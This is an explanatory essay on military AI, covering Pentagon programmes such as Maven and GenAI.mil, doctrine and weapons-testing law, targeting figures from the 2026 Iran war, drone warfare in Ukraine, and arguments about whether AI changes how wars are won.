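# AI in warfare: the debate over military doctrine, oversight, testing and reliability

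## Military AI, doctrine and weapons testing

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that normally requires human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in an aerial photograph or drafting a plan. Most public evidence about it comes from the United States. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) reported 378 uses of AI across its branches as of February 2026. This figure appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined uses including automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little prompting. Readers may learn almost nothing about one use from a finding about another, so it helps to sort the uses before asking how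 well they work.

### Advisers, weapons and office assistants

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans for a person to approve. The best-known example is Maven. The name refers to both the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, which began in 2017, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software platform that grew out of it. Maven identifies objects in imagery and video for military commands and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time, but people decide how to respond.

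Other AI is built into the weapon itself. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a researcher and former Army aviation officer, reports that in Ukraine a company called The Fourth Law provides AI guidance modules for drones at $300 apiece. This guidance matters because jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. With "terminal guidance", the pilot chooses a target and the drone keeps flying towards it after the link is lost. Many of these drones are attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Steckler puts the price of most attritable drones in Ukraine below $1,000.

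The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, the directive's categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the software is. A crude drone that picks its own targets counts as autonomous, while a very advanced missile that homes in on a target its crew selected counts as semi-autonomous.

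The Pentagon offers general language models to people whose work may have little to do with weapons. Its platform, GenAI.mil, includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) and attracts about half a million heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

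*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes officers who write the Army's manuals and use language models to search hundreds of texts for historical examples and to start drafts. In one case, a model based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual. The officer setting the test caught the mistake only because they already knew the subject. A less expert colleague might well have missed it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's general tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

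### What doctrine is and how it changes

Doctrine is the set of official principles by which a military organises, trains and fights. In the U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019), it also includes the tactics, techniques, procedures and vocabulary that support those principles, and it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". Doctrine also helps keep orders short. For example, a commander can order a zone reconnaissance in a few words because everyone has learned the same list of tasks it involves.

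The Army arranges its doctrine in tiers, with fundamental principles at the top, field manuals on how to conduct operations below them, and publications on techniques for particular tasks at the bottom. It expects to revise the bottom tier most often. These tiers provide a rough way to judge large claims about AI. A better way of flying a small drone calls for a new techniques publication, but if AI really changed how wars are won, the Army would eventually have to rewrite its principles.

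New doctrine comes mainly from experience, as units pass on methods that worked, and from what the Army calls concepts. A concept is a proposal for fighting in a significantly different way, usually 5 to 15 years ahead. The Army tests concepts in experiments, drops some, and writes the rest into doctrine or into changes of organisation, training and equipment. Since 1905 its top manual on operations has gone through 22 editions, on average about five years apart, though one gap lasted from 1923 to 1939. The Army estimates that, after publication, the force often needs one to three years to understand a major change fully, and that the change can take up to five years to spread everywhere. The primer warns against adopting unproven concepts too quickly, which can lead to failed operations, and against neglecting proven ones.

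The Army has reversed part of this order with drones. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026) describes how the service gives new drones to soldiers first, then revises doctrine based on what they learn. "As operational forces gain expertise, we can better determine what the doctrine should say," said Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office. The March 2025 update to the operations manual already reflects some of this, with instructions for commanders to "protect against constant observation" and to make first contact with the enemy using sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest possible element. Both instructions respond to drones in general and would make sense even if human pilots flew all of them.

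Equipment that arrives without doctrine can go unused. Steckler reports that in 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard the story from a defence official, blames a lack of doctrine and training. This is a single anecdote, and the captain may have been right to wait. Even with doctrine on how to use the software, the crew would have needed test results to know whether it worked.

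### From requirement to fielding

An American weapon ordinarily starts as a requirement, a military service's statement of a capability it needs. For years the services put requirements through a formal process called JCIDS, which the Pentagon has now abolished. Steckler calls the process onerous but argues that it at least clarified what the military needed.

A contractor then develops the system. During development, engineers test whether the design meets its specifications, usually under controlled conditions, then fix what fails and test again. This is called developmental testing. In operational testing, which comes later, typical military users operate the system under realistic combat conditions to show how it performs with ordinary crews, in bad weather and against an opponent who interferes. A sensor that worked well for its engineers on a clear day can perform poorly in these tests.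 The system is then fielded, meaning that units receive it for real use.

Federal law distinguishes operational testing from developmental testing. Section 139 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". It also establishes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office independently oversees such testing. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it.

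Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Code defines low-rate production as the minimum quantity needed to supply articles for the tests, set up a production base and allow an orderly increase in production. The director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. After the tests, the director reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Simulation alone does not satisfy the rule, and the contractor's employees generally may not help conduct the test.

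The production rule in section 4171 applies only to major programmes, although Steckler describes the law as requiring field tests of all weapons, equipment and munitions. The rule also restrains production more than use, because the Pentagon may send a major system into operations before the director has reported, in which case the report must follow as soon as practicable.

Since December 2025 some programmes have been able to avoid initial operational testing altogether. Section 218 of that year's defence act, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, creates an alternative pathway for programmes that the defence secretary designates and for new software-related programmes. New AI software is an obvious candidate. Programmes on the pathway must collect test data continuously and give DOT&E unrestricted access to it, but the director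 cannot insist on a particular test plan. It is less clear how many programmes will qualify. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, concludes that certain software programmes can get access to the pathway but are not guaranteed it.

The ordinary process for fielding a military system can take years even when the request is urgent. Steckler recounts the history of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting support that grew out of an urgent request to the Navy in 2011. Northrop Grumman won a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. The Navy cleared it for operations only in 2019, after six more years of development and assessment. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give the aircraft up. The eight years between request and clearance illustrate how slow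 the process can be, but the history also shows that an aircraft can fly soon after the contract is awarded and still have accidents after it is cleared.

### Why AI strains this path

All this testing depends on troops using the same system that the testers examined, for roughly the purpose the testers had in mind. Conventional weapons mostly meet this condition. They differ from AI systems in degree, since missile-defence systems and aircraft also get new software, and Steckler notes that the THAAD missile-defence system failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. Between upgrades, though, such weapons stay as they were when approved.

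An AI model may not stay the same for more than a few months. GenAI.mil relied on Google's Gemini until the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok around the start of September 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The Pentagon spent months on security testing before it approved ChatGPT for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The developer may already have a newer model by the time such a review ends. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing of a weapon system whenever its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. That is easy to do for a missile upgraded once every few years, but a model that changes several times a year would need almost constant testing. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons.

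A language model's uses are as hard to define as the model itself. The Fire Scout's testers knew they were assessing a surveillance helicopter, but nobody can write a test plan for everything that 2 million people will type into a language model. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described how officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress. A test of how well a model summarises supply records would be weak evidence of how well it produces those reports.

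The debate over testing centers on two measures, accuracy and reliability. Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct on a stated set of cases. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Neither measure is much use for predicting performance in other cases or conditions. For example, if a model correctly identifies 95 of 100 tanks photographed in a desert, that score does not show how well it will identify tanks in a snowbound town.

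Distribution shift is the engineering term for a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. In war, the enemy has good reason to cause it. US Marines once got past a camera that used AI to spot people. Some disguised themselves as trees and others hid under cardboard boxes, tricks that presumably would not have fooled a human sentry for long.

The Pentagon needs assurance, meaning the evidence and procedures that justify confidence that a system will behave as intended. One large trial before full production can provide much of this for a helicopter. A model that changes every few months also needs checks after fielding, and much of the debate is about how far those checks can replace the earlier trial.

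### From Maven to an "AI-first" force

By early 2017, drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up the Project Maven team to deal with it. His memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), called for computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to detect and classify objects in drone footage from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to add this software to existing programmes in 90-day sprints. It concentrated first on 38 classes of objects, according to a Department of Defense account from that year.

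Project Maven's team started with six members. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Maven's software was in use against ISIS within months, when most defence programmes took years or decades to reach the battlefield. Google was one of the contractors. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) records that details of Google's role spread among its staff and then to the public, setting off a wider argument about whether technology companies should build algorithms for war at all. Thousands of employees protested, and Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract, though Maven continued without it.

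In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work, on the reasoning that people adopt a system sooner when they trust it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced an earlier AI centre in 2022, became responsible for AI policy and adoption. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and emphasized speed. Within months the United States was at war with Iran, and Maven, which by then included frontier models, helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

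### Two disputes

One dispute is over whether AI will change how wars are won, and therefore the highest-level principles of military doctrine. Those who doubt this expect AI to provide faster and cheaper ways of doing familiar things. The other dispute is over whether a force should show that a system is accurate and reliable before fielding it, or field it early and learn from use.

People's views on how much AI will change war do not determine whether they favour fast adoption or thorough testing. An officer convinced that AI will decide the next war may insist on proof that a system works, because an unreliable one could lose that war. Another may see AI as a modest office aid and be willing to distribute it immediately, since little depends on it. Steckler finds that AI has not yet changed the nature of how America fights, but he wants the Pentagon to adopt it faster, and he would keep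 and modernise the testing that slows adoption.

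## The case that AI changes the rules of war

People who expect AI to change how wars are won mostly argue that it removes limits that shaped military doctrine. A headquarters could attack only as many targets as its staff could process. Good aircraft and ships were expensive, so a force had few of them. A remotely piloted weapon became useless when it lost its radio link. Troops fought with equipment specified many years earlier.

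Hegseth's AI strategy predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Steckler notes that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has compared AI's effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons, and that Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. Christian Brose, who ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before joining Anduril, made the case more fully in *The Kill Chain* (2020). He wanted the United States to replace small numbers of expensive crewed platforms with large numbers of cheap autonomous ones, and to judge its forces by how fast they can find a target, decide and act.

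General Chris Donahue, who commanded the Army's 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, made the argument in terms of competition. "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this," he told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on Project Maven is reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). His argument holds only if AI gives an adversary a real advantage, so the case depends on the mechanisms that might produce one.

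### Faster targeting

To attack a target, a military has to notice it, confirm what it is, choose a weapon, get approval and check the result. Much of the delay used to come from moving information between these steps. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

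The US military's Maven software puts the steps from detecting a target to striking it on one screen. Computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target in live imagery, and an operator checks it. The software then compares nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator picks one, orders the attack and watches the result. Previously, people moved each detection by hand through eight or nine systems, according to the head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

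AI challenges the older principle that a force needs a large staff and a lot of time to attack many targets well. The best public evidence against that principle comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites an assessment that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Kraus reports some wartime evidence too. In 2022 the corps used Maven to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in a day.

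Some of the much larger numbers from the 2026 war with Iran count targets that American forces struck, while others count targets that the software could process. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, supplied the strike figures. Its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). By 6 April, the 38th day of what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the total two days later. It included more than 2,000 command-and-control nodes and 1,500 air-defence targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*. More than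 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning they emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY's account of Caine's briefing.

The evidence for the processing figures is much weaker. The figures are usually reported as a rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, then to 5,000 once Maven included a language model. CSIS traces the tenfold and fivefold gains to one anonymous official, whom Manson quotes in the book, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military. GZERO Media (2026) describes Manson's figures as the number of targets the system "could process" in a day. The Pentagon has not published any measurements to support the figures or a definition of processing. The figures also count targets whether or not Maven identified them correctly.

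Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day, a third of what computer vision alone could supposedly handle and 7% of the figure with a language model. If the processing figures are right, the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets, rather than targeting software, must have limited the pace of strikes for most of the war.

If AI had a real effect, it was most likely on the first day of the war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that CENTCOM used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. But in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI" and that CENTCOM had acknowledged using AI tools without naming Maven. Planners could have chosen many of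 those targets before the war began. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, Manson also said that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets.

Comparisons with earlier wars also leave the size of the gain unclear. CSIS calls the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If Cooper meant the number of targets, American forces managed about half as many in 2003 without Maven, rather than a tenth. The two claims are easier to reconcile if Maven's main effect is to save labour. That would still matter a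 good deal, because an army can hide and move a headquarters of 20 people far more easily than one of 2,000.

### Cheap mass in Ukraine

American forces have long relied on a few costly platforms, each better than anything the enemy has. Advocates of cheap mass think large numbers of drones inexpensive enough to lose can now beat such a force, and their main evidence is the war in Ukraine.

Ukrainian official sources attribute to drones 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, or about 70%, according to the latest monthly figures cited by Rushton (2026) in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a single branch of its military, recorded 2,699 Russians killed or wounded in the first five days of October, up from 1,931 in the same days of September. Their commander, Robert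 Brovdi, gave reporters those numbers, according to Taradiuk (2026) in *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says*.

Ukraine supplied all these figures while at war, and its counting method could make the drone share too high or too low. Ukrainian officials check video of each drone casualty, and units earn points for verified hits, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. Crews therefore have a strong reason to document every hit, and drones film their own attacks, while artillery crews often can't see the results of theirs. Brovdi argues that the true toll is higher because pilots count only verified losses, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (2026). The former Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave a higher drone share of over 95%, but for battlefield strikes rather than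 casualties, according to Army Technology's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

The change in tactics is harder to dispute than the counts. A Ukrainian military spokesperson told reporters in September that drones can now hit vehicles up to 20 kilometres from the front, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. Massing troops unseen has also become difficult. Ukraine shot down 24,000 Russian copter drones in August 2026, or one a day for every 1.5 kilometres of front (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). Any of them could have been used to spot a target and call in an attack. Armies have organised ground offensives around concentrated armour since the 1930s, so this looks like a change to a principle and not only to a technique.

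It is less clear that AI caused this. The casualty figures do not separate drones that steer themselves from drones that a person flies all the way to the target, and Steckler finds that most drones in Ukraine are only as effective as their pilots. So far, the evidence that large numbers of cheap drones caused this is stronger than the evidence that AI did.

### Who wins the cost exchange

Cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends to stop it. Suppose a one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes, costs $35,000, and a Patriot interceptor missile costs $4 million. These round figures are close to public estimates from 2025, but actual prices vary with the model and order size. If the defender fires one missile at each drone, stopping 100 drones costs $400 million, about 114 times the $3.5 million the attacker spent. If crews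 fire two missiles at each drone to be safe, the ratio doubles.

The defender may still be right to fire, because a $4 million missile that saves a $100 million radar is worth its price. But repeated attacks can use up a stock of 100 missiles for $3.5 million, and the attacker can then send something more dangerous.

Cheaper defences can make it cost less to destroy an attack drone than to buy one. If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and hits half the time, the defender spends an average of $6,000 for each attack drone destroyed, about a sixth of what the attacker paid for it. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia escalated its attacks in 2026 with conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptor drones. By December Ukraine was shooting down 80% of the jet-powered ones, its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters.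 At that rate, Russia has to launch five for each one that gets through, so each arrival costs five times as much as a single drone. Drapatyi still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

Cost exchange favours whichever side has the cheaper weapon for the job, and that can be the defender. AI matters here because it may let a cheap airframe do work that once needed an expensive guidance system or a skilled pilot, as the $300 modules on Ukrainian drones are meant to do.

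### Lanchester's square law

The mathematical argument for larger forces dates from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. In this model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing.

Take 300 cheap drones against 100 costly platforms, and let each drone destroy platforms at one-fifth the rate at which each platform destroys drones. Write D for the surviving drones and P for the surviving platforms:

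- rate of drone losses = P
- rate of platform losses = 0.2 × D

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that 0.2 × D² − P² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

The drones start with a strength of 0.2 × 300² = 18,000, against 100² = 10,000 for the platforms. The difference is 8,000. When the last platform is gone, 0.2 × D² must equal 8,000, where D is the number of drones left, so D is 200. The drones win and lose only 100, even though each is one-fifth as effective as a platform.

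The break-even point is about 224 drones, so 2.24 times the numbers make up for a fivefold gap in quality. For the same money, drones therefore win whenever each costs less than about 45% of a platform's price. Small drones cost a tiny fraction of what a tank or warship costs, so under the law, the case for large numbers of cheap drones seems overwhelming.

But its assumptions are demanding. Both sides must know where their enemies are, have them all within range from the start, and shift fire at once from destroyed units to surviving ones. Effectiveness must stay constant, and neither side may receive reinforcements. If the terrain instead breaks the battle into a series of one-on-one duels, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, rather than its numbers squared. The drones' strength is then 0.2 × 300 = 60 against the platforms' 100, and the platforms win with 40 left.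 A long-range platform may also destroy many drones before they can attack.

One-way drones don't follow the law for a different reason: a drone that explodes on its target cannot go on fighting. If the defender shoots down 80% of 300 such drones, the 60 that get through can destroy at most 60 platforms.

A shortage of pilots also changes the outcome, and it gives AI a clearer role. If each drone needs its own pilot and there are only 100 pilots, 100 drones fly at a time and the other 200 replace losses. The same equations then give a draw, with both sides wiped out. With 50 pilots, the platforms win and 67 of them survive. A force that owns 300 drones gets the full benefit of the square law only if it can fly all 300 at once. Software that let one person direct many drones would make this possible without training hundreds more pilots.

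### Autonomy that survives jamming

Jamming is the main defence against remotely piloted drones, and it rests on the old assumption that an uncrewed weapon needs a link to a human controller. In the Lanchester example, jamming that halves the drones' effectiveness cuts their strength from 18,000 to 9,000, and the platforms win with about 32 left. A drone that navigated without GPS and made its decisions on board would be far less exposed to jamming.

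Ukrainian and Russian units have another solution: they connect drone and pilot by fibre-optic cable, which works over land at fairly short range. But a cable from a ship cannot cover the distances of a war over Taiwan, as Manson told Bateman, so American planners have a stronger reason to want autonomy in the Pacific than Ukraine's example alone would suggest. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the region, has described a "hellscape" of autonomous and other systems that would hold off a Chinese invasion for a month while more American forces arrived and diplomats worked.

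Manson reports on two weapons under development for this sort of war. Goalkeeper is a drone that launches from the side of a ship. Whiplash turns jet skis into autonomous weapons. The reasoning is that the United States cannot match China's shipbuilding but makes many jet skis. Developers have tested versions of both weapons in Ukraine or on the Black Sea.

Supporters also argue that autonomous drones can be less accurate at sea and still be useful. If commanders declared part of the ocean a war zone and gave civilian ships time to leave, a drone might only need to detect an object there. American forces would have to keep their own ships out of the area, and some civilian crews might not get the warning. Drones' onboard systems have not yet been good at recognising specific targets, so this part of the case is mostly a forecast.

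### Adapting in weeks

The slow process of specifying and fielding military equipment works when that equipment stays useful for decades. People who think AI changes war expect the advantage to go to whichever side can modify its weapons and software fastest during the fighting.

AI models can be updated much faster than hardware such as a warship's hull, as Maven's first months in support of Ukraine show. In early 2022 its algorithms were poorly suited to snow and tanks. Manson recounts that American staff gathered more satellite images, called companies such as Microsoft and Amazon for improvements, and retrained the models overnight, using the long columns of Russian armour approaching Kyiv as training material.

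Ukraine's military purchasing has a similar feedback loop. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on equipment in an internal marketplace, so the crews doing the fighting have some say in what the army buys next. But the system rewards whatever produces verified hits, which may not always be what wins the war. Work such as supply or evacuation, which doesn't produce video of destroyed targets, needs another source of funding.

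Rapid adaptation also makes any single advantage short-lived, as the contest between jet-powered drones and interceptors suggests. Hegseth drew this conclusion in a speech on 30 September 2026, saying Ukraine's lesson is that a force needs a system built to adapt, "not that one type of drone wins wars" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also claimed "enormous implications" for doctrine and for "the assumptions that have governed warfare for decades". The argument about adaptation is more persuasive than the claims about nuclear weapons, because it would hold even if today's drones turned out to be easy to stop.

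### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, in the same speech. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Combatant commands normally run operations, while the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment. The new command would have some "service-like authorities" so that people who use drones in combat could work directly with the people who buy and build them. The services are also creating careers in robotics, and each will set up a component of the command.

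A team called Project Agincourt has a year to build the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders are Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Their memo of 30 November calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January and initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the memo's mission statement for the command, which includes "winning the cost exchange" and so makes the economic argument for cheap mass part of an official task.

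Kraus notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and another $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control. Some of the people shaping the plans also stand to gain from them. Luckey, whose company sells autonomous weapons, will join Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich in directing Project Meridian, a separate study of future warfare that Hegseth announced the same day. Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* that the arrangement invites conflicts of interest.

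Project Agincourt is named after the battle of 1415 in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger, armoured French army. Hegseth called the longbow a new technology, but English archers had used it to beat the French at Crécy in 1346. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

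## The case that AI changes tools more than it changes war

Salinas and LeVay (2026) argue in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* that a lethal new weapon need not bring a new kind of war. They point out that European armies kept their cavalry despite the longbow's victories at Crécy and Agincourt. The longbow needed open ground, prepared positions and time to set up, and a disciplined opponent could deny the archers all three. In 2025, Salinas and LeVay had argued that drones were at the forefront of a military revolution.

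Sceptics disagree about why the change will be limited. Some think armies adapt to each new weapon until familiar methods work again. Others expect AI to make human judgment more valuable, and still others think the main obstacle is reorganising a force to use AI. A drone that made tanks useless would refute the claim about adaptation but not the one about judgment.

### How armies adapt

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the best-known argument for continuity in "Back in the Trenches", a 2023 article in Foreign Affairs. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), his shorter version in Military Times, begins by comparing tank losses in Ukraine with those in the world wars. Few people called the tank obsolete after the earlier losses, but many did after Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in the first year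 and a half. Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and Germany lost 113% of its opening stock in 1943, which was possible only because its factories kept building more.

Loss rates are an imperfect measure because they depend on how often commanders risk their tanks. Russia has since largely stopped sending tanks into assaults, which would reduce its losses but would not show that tanks are still effective.

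Biddle's other measure is the number of casualties per hundred artillery rounds. He puts it at about two in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine. He sees a slow, steady rise, though the Ukraine figure is nearly three times that of the Second World War. His Ukraine estimate also relies on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties and assumes that artillery caused 85% of them.

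That assumption is now out of date. A Ukrainian brigade commander cited in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* estimated that artillery caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023, but later attributed 80% to drones. Newer figures allow a rough update of Biddle's calculation. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, or 270,000 in a 30-day month. If they caused the 32,739 Russian losses that Ukraine attributed to drones in September 2026, the rate is about 12 losses per hundred drones. The comparison is loose because some drones only carry cameras, others hit vehicles, and the Ukrainian count leaves out soldiers who recovered. Still, it suggests that drones became the main cause of casualties partly because Ukraine uses so many of them, and not only because each one is so deadly.

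Biddle thinks new weapons disappoint because their targets respond. Russia, for instance, learned to jam the GPS signals that guided American HIMARS rockets. He gives more weight to how troops change their behaviour by spreading out, taking cover and hiding. Hiding still worked in the fighting for Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine. A senior Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russians could slip into the city at a time in fog or rain, but no more than 10 in fair weather, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*.

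The evidence on dispersion is less favourable. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that Russian casualties should have levelled off or fallen in late 2025, once units had fully dispersed, but did not. It describes isolated soldiers using cardboard signs to surrender to drones. But total casualties also depend on how often Russia attacked and how many drones Ukraine had, so they cannot show whether dispersion protected the average soldier.

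Sceptics also doubt that drones can win battles without other forces. *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes Ukraine's recovery partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them with infantry and artillery. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox's argument that drones cannot take or hold ground. That is becoming less clear, as machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, according to Livingstone (2026) in *‘We don’t have infantry’*. Even so, Ukrainian infantry went in to secure the positions after the surrenders that Small Wars Journal describes.

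Salinas and LeVay go further and argue that drones look decisive because Russia manoeuvres badly. Russian forces failed to win control of the air or coordinate their tanks, infantry and supplies, then dug in and became easy targets. This explanation fits the failed advance on Kyiv in 2022, but it is hard to test if being stopped by drones is itself taken as proof that an army manoeuvres badly. Salinas and LeVay concede that Western analysts, themselves included, may have been too quick to judge Russia by Western standards.

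### Drones in three earlier wars

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested the idea of a drone revolution more systematically in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They reasoned that, if the idea were true, drones should help attackers by getting past air defences, help weaker sides catch up, and make close combat unnecessary. They looked for these effects in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020.

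In Libya, the UN-recognised government received Turkish drones in 2019 but could not overcome its enemy's air defences. It lost 22 of its 24 drones by mid-2020. It began to do better only after Turkey also sent anti-aircraft missiles, jammers and skilled operators. In Syria, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, then used drones to attack them or direct artillery. When Syrian troops switched from phones to paper messages, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage.

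Drones were only part of Azerbaijan's advantage in Nagorno-Karabakh, the war that looked like the best case for a revolution in warfare. They destroyed around 60 air-defence systems early on, but Azerbaijan was also the stronger side, with a defence budget more than three times Armenia's. It used old light aircraft, converted to fly by remote control, as decoys, and Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their radars to track them. At Shusha, the most important battle of the war, fog kept the drones away, and about 400 Azerbaijani special forces fought at close range after a five-day march to the city.

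Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones are useful when skilled people combine them with jammers, artillery and aircraft. Their study is strong evidence against the idea that a weak army can win just by buying drones. But most of the drones it covers weigh more than 600 kilograms, so it doesn't show that the same air defences would stop thousands of small, cheap drones, each flown at a single soldier.

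### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sets out the economics behind this argument and divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

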